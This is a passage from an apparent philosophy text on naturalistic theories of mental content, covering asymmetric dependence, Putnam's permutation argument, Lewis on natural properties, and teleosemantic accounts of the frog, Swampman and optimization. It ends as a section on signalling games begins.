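The requirement about time deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean *food*.

Cummins tests the theory on mice and shrews. Mice cause a man's *mouse* state by looking mousey to him, and so do shrews. One could therefore imagine breaking the link from mice to the mousey look, the link from shrews to that look, or the link from the look to the *mouse* state.

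| Broken link | Do mice still cause the state? | Do shrews still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| From mousey looks to the state | No | No |
| From shrews to mousey looks | Yes | No |
| From mice to mousey looks | No | Yes |

Fodor's account requires that shrews wouldn't cause the state if mice didn't. That is true if mousey looks no longer cause the state, but not if mice stop looking mousey, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease. The account also requires that mice would still cause the state if shrews didn't, and here Fodor has to suppose that the man has learned to tell shrews from mice by their looks. Cummins admits that Fodor could specify a different way for the causal link to fail in each case, but he doubts that a condition tailored in this way explains why the state means *mouse*.

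The table also suggests that the state should mean *mousey look*. Mice affect the state only because mousey looks do, but mousey looks would still affect it even if mice no longer produced them. Fodor replies, as Boghossian reports in *Naturalizing Content*, that someone with suitable beliefs can recognise a cow from almost any glimpse, smell or sound, so there is no definite list of appearances for the state to mean. This is plausible for people, who can draw on any amount of background knowledge, but it helps less with a simple device that has one sensor and a fixed threshold.

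The main objection is that asymmetric dependence seems to presuppose meaning. A mental symbol is a physical event in the brain, and a well-placed electrode could produce it whether or not dogs could. The natural explanation of why foxes produce it only because dogs do is that the symbol means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs. But then the meaning explains the dependence, which is the reverse of what Fodor wanted. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, finds the same difficulty in the counterfactuals. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". If pretenders didn't have this effect, he suggests, that would probably be because the word meant something else, in which case real soldiers wouldn't cause its use either, so the dependence runs both ways. Fodor can avoid this only by imagining people who always see through the pretence, and Putnam thinks such people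 are much further from actual life than people who use the word differently.

Boghossian argues that the difficulty is more general. If humans could tell a substance, ABC, from water only in gravitational fields too strong for anyone to survive, then ABC would cause "water" thoughts whenever water would, in every situation a person could be in. "Water" still wouldn't mean *water or ABC*, so its meaning must depend on more than what would cause "water" thoughts.

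### Information has no direction

The standard measure of how much one variable tells us about another is their *mutual information*. Let *X* be the level in a tank and *Y* the reading on its gauge. Then

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers every possible pair of a level and a reading. If the two are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. Now suppose the tank is full half the time and empty half the time, and the gauge is right nine times out of ten in both cases. Each of the two correct pairs has a probability of 0.45 and each of the two incorrect pairs 0.05, whereas independence would give every pair 0.25. The mutual information is

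0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The order of *X* and *Y* affects neither the joint probability of a level and a reading nor the product p(x) p(y). Mutual information is therefore symmetric, I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), and the tank carries 0.53 bits about the gauge, although nobody thinks that the tank represents the gauge. Fodor makes the same point by noting that you can find out about the weather from a barometer, but you can also find out about the barometer from the weather, since a barometer is likely to read low in a storm.

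Dretske's definition isn't symmetric in the same way, because smoke might guarantee fire even if some fires gave off no smoke. But whenever a law makes two conditions guarantee each other, each indicates the other. One could also require that the thing represented cause the representation. That gives the right answer for the gauge but excludes commands, since the thermostat's *heat* comes before the warmth it is supposed to bring about.

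Mutual information is also an average over all the values of two variables, while content belongs to particular states. As Dretske says, one can average the amounts of information two messages carry but not their contents, such as the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

### Shared structure

A map seems to represent a region because its parts stand to one another as the parts of the region do. The strictest form of this relation is *isomorphism*. Let *A* be a set of things with a relation *R* among them, and *B* another set with a relation *S*. An isomorphism is a function *f* that pairs each member of *A* with a different member of *B*, leaves out no member of *B*, and preserves the relation:

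*R*(*a*, *a*′) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*a*′)).

Three dots in a row, ordered by *left of*, are isomorphic to three towns along a road, ordered by *west of*. A structural match also seems to allow for error, because if a mapmaker pairs each dot with a town but puts two dots in the wrong order, the pairing doesn't preserve the relation.

But the dots are also isomorphic to three sisters ordered by *older than*, and the sisters are isomorphic to the dots. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical objection, against Bertrand Russell's view that we learn only about the structure of the external world through perception. Any three things, say a spoon, a hat and a candle, can be paired with the dots in any way. We can then define a relation *S* that holds between two of these things exactly when *left of* holds between their dots. If the dots for the spoon, hat and candle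 run from left to right, the spoon bears *S* only to the hat and the candle, the hat bears *S* only to the candle, and the candle bears *S* to nothing. Defining *S* this way guarantees that the pairing is an isomorphism.

The trick works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. Someone who says that the world has the same structure as a map, without saying which relations count, has told us only that the world contains enough things. The misdrawn map also fits the towns perfectly under some relation, so its error disappears as Joan's did.

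Counting only real relations, such as distance, and not relations made up as lists of pairs, would exclude *S* but not *older than*. Landau and Keren raise a similar problem for the structural matches that researchers find between AI models, since two models can organise their inputs alike and this does not settle what the states of either represent.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam showed that the same freedom exists for a whole language. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry, and Nana is on the mat. Let π be a *permutation*, a function that rearranges these things. It sends the cat to the cherry, the cherry to the mat and the mat to the cat. We can then reinterpret every word so that it refers to whatever π assigns to its usual referent.

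| Expression | Usual reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the cherry |
| "cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | the pair (cat, mat) | the pair (cherry, cat) |

On the usual scheme, "Nana is on a mat" is true because the cat is on the mat. On the swapped scheme, "Nana" refers to the cherry, "mat" applies to the cat, and "is on" stands for a different relation, which holds of the cherry and the cat even though the cherry isn't sitting on the cat. The sentence is therefore still true. "A cherry is on a mat" is false on both schemes. On the swapped scheme, "cherry" applies to the mat, so the sentence would be true only if the new relation held of the mat and the cat, and it doesn't.

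The swap also preserves the truth value of every other sentence, however long. A word applies to a thing on the usual scheme exactly when it applies, on the swapped scheme, to the thing that π sends it to. The same holds for words that apply to pairs, so the simplest sentences keep their truth values. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they are attached to. "Something" and "everything" concern the whole domain, and π only rearranges its members.

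This means no list of true sentences, however complete, can show that "cat" refers to cats. According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not believe that reference is so indeterminate. He meant the argument to refute metaphysical realism, which he defined as the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test we could set, might be false.

The thermostat that doubles as a trading program is a similar case, because relabelling its inputs and outputs changes neither its update rule nor the outputs it produces. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, give a more elaborate interpretation of the kind of neural network behind most language models. They interpret each position in a vector as a property and specify how the network's operations preserve or change these properties. They also state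 that their framework doesn't explain why a state has one content rather than another. Putnam's argument gives a reason to expect this, because one consistent interpretation can usually be permuted into others.

### "Just more theory"

The obvious reply to Putnam is that cherries don't cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that this is just more theory. We can illustrate this by adding the word "cat" to the little world as a fourth object, which π leaves where it is, and adding the verb "causes" to the language. On the usual scheme, "causes" holds of the cat and the word. On the swapped scheme, it holds of the cherry and the word, so "A cat causes the word 'cat'" is true on both. If someone adds "reference is causal connection" to her theory, the swap reinterprets that sentence along with all the others.

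Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that the causal relation itself, not the sentence about it, fixes reference. Michael Devitt had said much the same the year before. On a causal theory, a scheme is acceptable only if it pairs words with the things that cause their use. In the four-object world, the cat causes the use of "cat" and the cherry doesn't, whatever "causes" refers to. The swapped scheme makes the sentence about causation true, but the theory excludes it because it pairs "cat" with something that doesn't cause its use.

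Lewis also explains why Putnam's answer can seem unbeatable. Any reply has to use words, and Putnam can always ask what those words refer to. He could keep asking even if the reply had correctly described the relation that gives its own words their reference, so Lewis holds that winning the dispute would not show that Putnam is right.

Lewis thinks the real appeal of Putnam's answer is the idea that words refer as they do because we have decided that they should. "We interpret our languages or nothing does", Putnam wrote. If that were so, any constraint on reference would be something we had said or thought, and would itself need interpreting, which is the interpreter regress again. Lewis avoids the regress by denying that our intentions settle how reference works.

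I think this reply succeeds against the claim that nothing *could* fix reference, but a causal theorist still has to say which causal relation fixes it.

Putnam adds that what people call "the cause" of something depends on their interests. Suppose a man ignores his doctor's advice about diet and exercise, has high blood pressure, and suffers a heart attack. Some will say his habits caused it and others will say his blood pressure did, depending on what they want to know. If the cause of a thought depends on interests in the same way, a causal theory of content relies on interests, which are already about something. A causal theorist can avoid this by counting every contributing cause, but then the light and the retinal pattern count as much as the dog.

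### Natural properties

For the missing constraint, Lewis preferred an idea he took from G. H. Merrill, that collections whose members are really alike make better referents than arbitrary ones. Most collections are arbitrary. Lewis's example of an arbitrary object consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He did not rely on causal connections because he thought they affect reference mainly through descriptions, such as "the trees that cause me to say 'beech'", and he agreed that descriptions are just more theory.

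This *naturalness* comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things. Grue things (green if first examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue) form a less natural class still. For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making its speakers' theory true against giving their words natural referents.

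This counts against Newman's relation *S*, which is only a list of pairs. It also counts against the swapped scheme, because "is on" now stands for a relation that we can define only in terms of the permutation. The word "cat" adds little to the problem, since cherries are about as natural a kind as cats. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains, the constraint is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true, so that a theory can be wrong about the world again.

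Putnam called Lewis's privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover such classes, and that a physicalist should accept that claim. This is a fair answer for mass and charge. We can be less confident about cats, and even less about mortgages, because nobody has written out the definitions whose lengths Lewis wants to compare.

Naturalness also only partly solves the problem of error. *Cat* is more natural than *cat or small fox in bad light*, so Lewis can reject the second reading of Joan's state. But *carnivore* is a natural class too, and on that reading Joan was right about the fox. Lewis concedes that some indeterminacy may remain, because brief stages of rabbits' lives and attached rabbit parts seem to him hardly less eligible as referents than rabbits.

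### What tracking leaves open

The permutation argument shows that content depends on more than which sentences are true or which interpretations are consistent. It doesn't show that Joan's state might be about cherries, because cherries have never affected it. Causal connections narrow the candidates to things that do affect the state, such as cats, foxes at dusk and patterns on the retina. Which of Joan's responses are mistakes depends on which candidate her state is about, but we can't use the causal connection to choose between them because it is also present when she is mistaken.

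The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with just two candidate contents. The height of a column of mercury in a tube depends on both the temperature and the pressure of the air, so people can use the same device to measure either. Suppose the column moves because the pressure changes while the temperature stays the same. The new reading is wrong if the device is a thermometer but correct if it is a pressure gauge.

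## How goals and functions fix content

Which of the mercury column's readings are wrong depends on whether it is for measuring temperature or pressure. It can be for measuring temperature even if it does so badly. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that explain content by such functions. On these theories, a state can be wrong because the state, or a mechanism that produces or uses it, has a function and can fail to perform it.

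The mercury column has whatever function its makers or users intend, so its content is derived from their intentions. If every function came from someone's intentions, teleosemantics could not explain where content comes from, because intentions already have content. Its defenders therefore start from biological functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood, which nobody intended.

### What a heart is for

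Philosophers of biology use "function" in at least two senses. One is *causal-role function*, which Robert Cummins described in 1975. Physiologists and engineers explain how a system does something complicated by breaking the activity down into what each part does, and a part's function is what it contributes to that activity. The function therefore depends on which activity someone is explaining. The heart's function is to pump in an account of circulation, but to make a thumping sound in an account of how a doctor diagnoses illness with a stethoscope.

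The *etiological* account appeals instead to the history that explains why the part exists. Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), gave an influential version for physiology. An item X in an organism O has the proper function of doing F if:

1. Items of X's type did F in O's ancestors, which contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives).
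2. Their doing F caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces X.

Ancestral hearts both pumped and thumped, but only the pumping helped anyone survive, so only pumping is a proper function.

Suppose a baby has a heart too deformed to pump. On the etiological account, the heart still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, so it is malfunctioning. On the causal-role account, a part's functions are among the things it does or is disposed to do. This heart has no disposition to pump, so pumping is not its function and it isn't malfunctioning. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) makes this a main objection to all accounts of function that leave out history.

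Some defenders of causal roles reply that the baby's heart malfunctions because it is unlike most hearts. But then if an epidemic damaged most people's hearts, the damaged ones would count as working properly. Other defenders say that biology can do without the concept of malfunction. That may be true of biology, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain error.

The two notions are closer than this dispute suggests. In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths (1993) defines a trait's proper functions as the causal roles that explain how it contributed to the fitness of its bearers' ancestors. On this view, the etiological account applies Cummins's kind of analysis to the past. Several philosophers count only recent selection, because penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but flippers are not for flying.

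Many beliefs are new, and natural selection cannot have favoured a state that has never occurred before. Millikan deals with this by adding *derived* proper functions. If a mechanism's function is to do something by making items suited to the circumstances, each item inherits a function from it. A chameleon on an unusual carpet may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern still has the function of matching the carpet, because the mechanism that made it has the function of matching the chameleon's skin to its background.

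Saying that a heart is supposed to pump means only that hearts were selected for pumping. It doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. Defenders of teleosemantics hope that saying a belief is supposed to be true likewise implies no obligation.

### The frog

Philosophers usually test these theories on the example of a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark things moving past. Most of these things are flies, but the frog will also snap at a moving black pellet. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a simplified version of the mechanism. The frog's retina contains an array of cells, each of which sends the tongue to one particular place when it fires strongly enough. The cells inhibit one another, so only one triggers the tongue at a time. Let *R* be the firing of the cell that sends the tongue to a certain place.

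When all goes well, a fly reflects light, the light makes a moving pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern triggers *R*, and the frog catches the fly with its tongue. The fly nourishes the frog, which survives to breed. *R* correlates with every one of these steps. If *R* means *food* or *fly*, the frog is wrong when a pellet triggers *R*, but if *R* means *small dark moving thing*, the frog is right.

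Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Nothing can indicate falsely, but a state can fail to indicate what it is supposed to, so the proposal allows for error. It is hard to decide what *R* is supposed to indicate. *R* helped the frog's ancestors by indicating food, but it indicated food by indicating small dark moving things, and it indicated those by indicating a pattern on the retina. Selection for indicating food was therefore also selection for indicating the other two.

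Dretske noticed this problem himself, in the case of certain ocean bacteria that cannot live where there is much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down to mud with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets have given a false reading if their function is to indicate where the low-oxygen mud is, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

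Dretske's solution was to require learning. If someone can learn any number of new ways to detect chairs, whether by sight, touch or the sound of chair legs scraping a floor, there is no fixed list of sensory signs that her state could be about instead of chairs. But this requirement would mean that inborn perceptual states have no determinate content, including *R* if the frog's response is inborn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, Dretske seems to have given up the general requirement by 1988.

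### What the tongue needs

Millikan's solution is to look at the *consumer*, the mechanism that uses the state. The frog's visual system produces *R*, and the mechanism that fires the tongue consumes it. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog. The content of *R* is what *R* had to correspond to in order to explain the consumer's success on the past occasions when it got food and so helped such mechanisms to spread. Retinal patterns, darkness and smallness don't explain that success, because they don't nourish the frog. *R* had to correspond to food within reach of the tongue, so it means *there is frog food there now*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

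On this account, *R* need only have coincided with food often enough for the ancestors to benefit. The correlation could have been unreliable, with most of the specks they snapped at inedible. The account also covers signals between animals, which game theorists have modelled formally. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose length and direction vary with the distance and direction of the flowers. The bees that follow the dance find the nectar only if a certain rule connects the dance to the flowers' location, and this rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

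(Wu's charge that teleosemantics presupposes representation is aimed at this appeal to use, but a tongue can use *R* as the peg in the toy car uses its groove.)

One objection is that the tongue also needed oxygen in the air and normal gravity, yet *R* surely doesn't mean *food, and gravity is normal*. Several of Millikan's readers reply that the content includes only conditions specific to *R*, whereas gravity is normal whether or not *R* occurs. A fly that carries a disease or sits near a hungry crow is a harder case. Eating such a fly would not have helped an ancestor, so *R* might seem to mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of tracking such a complicated condition only if something reaching the eye carried information about it, and nothing does. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on what the producer can detect,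 so the consumer's needs alone no longer determine the content.

### What the eye responds to

In her later work, Neander argued that a sensory state represents the kind of cause that the system that produces it was selected for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So *R* means *small dark moving thing*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake. The theory still allows perceptual mistakes, since a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

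Neander needs a further condition to stop *R* from representing the pattern on the retina, which also causes *R*. Her condition excludes the retinal pattern because the visual system responded to such patterns as a means of responding to the things in front of the frog, not the other way round. On her account, *R* therefore represents the thing in front of the frog.

In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a case on which the two approaches disagree. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valleys at that time, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. The kimu need never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Millikan's theory, the state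 means roughly *no snorf this way*. On Neander's, it means *red*, which Pietroski thought any sensible theory should imply. Millikan accepts what her own theory implies, and Shea would assign the same content as she does if the kimu were simple creatures. He gives little weight to the intuition that the state means *red*, because people who imagine the kimu probably picture creatures that consciously see and enjoy red.

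The disagreement is partly about what content should explain. Neander follows neuroscientists who study how a toad's brain picks out prey, and they describe visual features such as size and motion. Shea wants to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark moving things that aren't food. If its state means *small dark moving thing*, the toad is right every time but still goes hungry, so Shea thinks this content explains the failure poorly. Neander could reply that the toad goes hungry because it correctly detects these things, snaps at them, and gets no food from them. That also explains the failure, without appealing to misrepresentation.

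### Beliefs that make actions succeed

An older idea also connects content with success, but it starts from belief and desire instead of biology. In 1927 Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. He thought one could say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful just when they are. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in the early 1990s under the name *success semantics*. On his view, a belief that P is a state that combines with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) gives the example of someone who wants exactly one desk in his room and turns down a friend's offer of another. Refusing gets him what he wants if there is already a desk in the room, so the state that combines with his desire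 to cause the refusal is the belief that there is one.

If we treat the frog's hunger as a desire for food, snapping fulfils that desire when there is food in front of the frog. *R* then means *food there*, as it does for Millikan, but this depends on what snapping would achieve now, not on what it achieved for the frog's ancestors.

Most actions depend on several beliefs. A woman who goes to the fridge for cheese relies on her beliefs that there is cheese inside, that the fridge is in a certain place, and that she can open it. David Papineau, who combines success semantics with natural selection, suggests finding the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, then comparing sets that share a belief to isolate its content. Even if all her beliefs are true, she may fail because of something she has no beliefs about, such as a sudden change in gravity. Shojaeenejad therefore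 borrows an idea from Bence Nanay and requires only that a belief's truth make success more probable, whether or not the agent's other beliefs are accurate.

The most serious objection is that the theory is circular. It explains the content of beliefs by the content of desires, but the obvious account of a desire for cheese is that it makes people do what would get them cheese *if their beliefs were true*. If the woman opens the fridge, she may want cheese and believe there is some inside, or she may want to cool her face and believe the fridge is cold. Either pair explains what she does, so we can't use her desire to establish her belief, or the reverse, until we have an independent way to fix one of them.

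Papineau starts with desires, and takes a desire's content to be the effect that natural selection or learning favoured it for producing. Functions of this sort don't depend on what anyone believes, so this breaks the circle. The account works well for hunger, but it is harder to apply to a man's wish to bury his broken phone under a magnolia, which has no history of selection, or to a wish for sunny weather, which can't bring about sunshine. Papineau could reply that such desires are built from concepts that already have content because of their role in simpler desires and beliefs, though he would need to show in detail how this works. He also has to choose which of a chain of effects is the desire's content, since hunger leads to eating, eating to nourishment, and nourishment to having more offspring.

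Whyte's solution uses the agent's present psychology. He held that the content of a *basic* desire is whatever removes the desire in a way that also reinforces the behaviour that led to its removal. The reinforcement requirement rules out a blow to the head, which can end a craving for chocolate but won't teach anyone to seek more blows. However, an imitation with the same taste, smell and crunch would end the craving and reinforce the behaviour just as well as chocolate. On Whyte's account the desire is then for chocolate or imitation chocolate, which is the disjunction problem again.

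Shojaeenejad replies that the starting point should be *immediate* desires, such as a desire for a chocolate-like taste. An imitation really does satisfy that desire, so it is no longer a counterexample. The theory then builds up in levels:

1. Reinforcing satisfaction fixes the content of immediate desires.
2. The first beliefs get their content from the way they help to fulfil immediate desires.
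3. More complex desires get their content from what they would make the agent bring about if those beliefs were true.
4. These desires fix the content of further beliefs, and so on.

The account isn't circular, because each level relies only on content that the theory has already explained. But it isn't obvious how it explains a desire for real chocolate. If an imitation tastes exactly like real chocolate, a belief that a bar is real and a belief that it merely tastes real are equally good guides to a chocolate-like taste. The difference has to show up in some other experience the agent cares about, perhaps because the imitation causes stomach ache. This may be enough for chocolate, but it is a lot to ask that every distinction people can draw in thought show up in an experience they care about.

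### Task functions

Shea sets beliefs and desires aside and concentrates on simpler states, such as those that guide a reaching arm. His account starts with the outcomes that a system produces. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Either producing it in the past contributed systematically to natural selection, to learning from feedback or to the organism's own survival, or someone designed the system to produce it.

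Learning can create functions within minutes. A volunteer in an experiment may learn to press the "F" key whenever a certain picture appears, because doing so earns points that she can exchange for money. Her recent history explains why she does it, although natural selection never favoured pressing "F". As an example of design, Shea imagines a robot that finds its way to a power source from many starting points and uses the energy to blow itself up. Blowing itself up is a task function only because of its designer's intentions, so Shea leaves such cases out of his explanation of underived content.

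A state's content then depends on which of its relations to the world most directly explains how the system performs its task function. The frog's task function is to catch a fly at a certain place. *R* may correlate better with the pattern on the retina than with flies, but the pattern helps explain the catch only because it correlates with flies. The content of *R* therefore concerns what is at the place where the tongue goes. It doesn't concern smallness or darkness, because these didn't help any frog survive. *Something worth eating* is too general, since the frog has other mechanisms for catching other prey. That leaves *fly* and *flying nutritious object*. Shea sees no reason to choose between them and says *R* represents something "flyish".

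| Theory | What determines the content of *R* | What *R* means | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | What *R* has the function of indicating | Not settled | Not settled |
| Millikan | What had to be there for the tongue to do its job | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | What the visual system was selected to respond to | Small dark moving thing | No |
| Success semantics | What would make snapping satisfy hunger | Food | Yes |
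| Shea | The correlation that best explains catching flies | Something flyish | Yes |

### Fly, food or dark speck

Fodor argued in 1990 that functions cannot determine whether a frog represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose that, where the frog lives, all flies are small dark moving things and vice versa. A mechanism for catching one is then a mechanism for catching the other, and he concluded that selection cannot favour one description over the other.

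The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can have different effects. Elliott Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of decreasing size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Similarly, ancestral frogs survived because the flies they ate were nutritious, not because the flies were dark.

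This defeats Fodor's argument as he stated it, but several properties may each have helped cause the selection. In 1995 Neander gave the example of an antelope population in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It increased the antelopes' oxygen uptake, which let them graze on higher ground with richer pasture, so they were healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's ancestors survived both because specks set off *R* and because the specks were food. Millikan and Neander each pick out one part of this causal history, but the history alone doesn't determine which part to pick.

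Nicholas Agar includes both parts, so that *R* means *small, dark, moving frog food*. Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which gives something like *fly*. Shea objects with an imagined rainforest frog that spawns in pools of water, almost all of which are inside pitcher plants. The plants explain why the sights and smells that guide the frog occur together. But the frog needs water, and it would not have failed if it had spawned in a pool elsewhere.

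Others accept that the content of *R* is somewhat indeterminate. This is less damaging than the disjunction problem was for causal theories, because *R* can still be false. If a stray electrical pulse sets off *R* when nothing is in front of the frog, *R* is false whether it means *fly*, *food* or *dark speck*. A frog that can only snap has no use for these distinctions. People can think about flies, food and dark specks separately because they can use each concept in many combinations and for many purposes, as when someone swats a fly she would never eat. A theory of human thought has to account for these distinctions, and none of these theories has yet done so in full.

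### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his heart has no function on the etiological account. On standard versions of teleosemantics, his brain states aren't about anything, so he has no belief about the swamp even when he says that it smells terrible.

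Many people find this incredible. The objection is stronger if consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. Swampman might then have a sensation of red, so it would presumably *seem* to him that something is red, and seeming is already a state with content. A defender can deny that consciousness depends only on the brain's present state, as Dretske did, or deny that a conscious creature must have states with content.

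Neander and Millikan reply to the Swampman objection by comparing content with water. Before people knew chemistry, they could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was never possible. In the same way, they say, a Swampman with beliefs is easy to imagine but impossible. Papineau claims only that teleosemantics describes what content consists of in the actual world, where there are no swampmen, so it doesn't matter whether a merely possible Swampman would have beliefs. Critics answer that if content reduces to selection, content without selection must be impossible. Neander and Millikan's reply avoids this problem, but it will persuade only people who already have good reasons to accept the theory.

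Shea offers one such reason, using two imagined systems that have just formed by accident. Catcher reliably reaches out and catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. Neither has ever gained anything from what it does, and Misser brings about its outcome as skilfully as Catcher does. Nothing yet makes catching a success or missing a failure, although we are tempted to describe them that way. If the role of content is to explain success and failure, it has nothing to explain in these systems. Catcher gains a task function once feedback from catching objects has shaped its behaviour, so on this view a swamp creature would begin to acquire content soon after it started to learn.

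Nanay instead defines functions without history. On this account, a trait's function is to do whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it exists. Shea objects that forward-looking accounts produce too many functions, because almost any effect would help an organism in some circumstances. They also can't readily explain why a trait exists, since its future benefits didn't cause it.

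*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) gives another argument against the appeal to history. Some philosophers of biology hold that natural selection is a statistical summary of births and deaths and doesn't cause anything. If they are right, selection can't be the causal basis of functions, and the paper proposes to base them on the adaptive activity of individual organisms instead. A defender of etiological functions could try to do without selection as a separate cause. Hearts that pumped blood helped particular ancestors survive and have young who inherited the same kind of heart, and this is a causal history even if "selection" is only a name for the overall pattern.

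### Optimized to reflect

Demski's essay *Teleosemantics!*, which proposed a self-drawing map, generalizes the theory so that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. This optimization can be natural selection, learning, deliberate design or the training of a language model.

The proposal explains why a gauge represents a tank even though the tank carries just as much information about the gauge. People choose and adjust gauges so that their readings fit the level of petrol, not the other way round. In Demski's terms, the map is the part that the process selects. A thermostat's setting also comes to match the temperature of the room, but this happens because the heating changes the room. Anscombe drew the same distinction between the detective's list and the shopper's.

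Lies are a problem for the proposal. Someone who says "the sun is green today" to deceive has not chosen the words to fit the facts, but still means that the sun is green. Demski answers that a whole community keeps its words accurate by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If he called a hose a "wire", he would mean a hose, but the word would still mean *wire*, because other speakers' efforts to keep that meaning outweigh his.

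*Teleosemantics & Swampman* (Demski, 2025) uses the Swampman case to distinguish two senses of "optimized". A thing is *historically* optimized if some process actually optimized it, and *structurally* optimized if treating it as optimized for some goal is a good way to predict what it is like. Swampman's thoughts fit his surroundings as well as Davidson's would, so they are structurally but not historically optimized. Demski regards the choice between the two senses as fairly open, since each has a drawback.

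The drawback of the historical sense is that Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing. Demski mostly accepts this because the case requires a miracle. He adds that Swampman's brain would start improving the fit between his thoughts and the world as soon as he looked around, so his thoughts might soon acquire meaning. He also worries that if every purpose comes from an earlier optimizer, then all aboutness is derived. But philosophers usually understand derived intentionality as coming from another mind. Natural selection has no mind, so a purpose that comes from selection alone needn't be derived in that sense.

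In the structural sense, Swampman has thoughts straight away, but other accidents have meaning too. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas will by chance form the shape "1+1=2" for an instant. Demski argues that expecting gas to spell out sums is a poor way to predict gas in general but works very well for this patch at this moment, so on the structural view the patch means that one and one make two. One of his readers, James Diacoumis, suggests requiring a producer and a consumer, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. But as Catcher and Misser show, without a history it is hard to say what the consumer is supposed to achieve.

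Ramana, Steve and John, in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, discuss how to make structural optimization more exact. Ramana thinks that evolution explains how things with functions came to exist but not what it is to have one, since a heart that formed in a swamp would still pump. John proposes a test based on compression. Sometimes the shortest program that generates a description of an object has the form

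argmax over *x* of objective(*x*), subject to constraints(*x*),

which means that it searches for the *x* that scores highest on some objective. If a program of this form is much shorter than any other, the object is well modelled as optimized for that objective. For example, a pile of driftwood might happen to contain pieces that fit together into a solid sphere. "Choose pieces that fit together" is a far shorter description than a list of every piece's shape. The weights of a neural network trained to play Go are another case, because the network's layout and training objective account for much of what would otherwise look random.

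Steve objects that the shortest description of anything, including a rock, may be the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. John answers that we should measure compression relative to what an observer already knows. But observers know different things, so an object might have a function relative to one observer and not another.

Millikan also objects to leaving out history. A heart with one torn valve is still easiest to describe as a faulty pump, so the structural account can allow for some malfunction. But if a heart is so deformed that "pump" is no longer a useful description of its shape, the account implies that it is no longer for pumping. By the same reasoning, if a frog's visual system were that badly damaged, its states could not be false, because they would no longer be about anything.

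## Content in signalling games

Teleosemantics treats the frog's eye as the producer of the state *R* and its tongue mechanism as the user. A *signalling game* is a mathematical model of the same arrangement that assigns numbers to how well the producer and user each do. Because the model specifies the whole game, a theorist can calculate which content each theory assigns to a signal and check whether that content can ever be false.

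David Lewis described signalling games in *Convention* (1969). His examples include a lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church could see whether the British army was coming by land or by sea, but he could only hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere, who could prepare the defences, could see only the lanterns.

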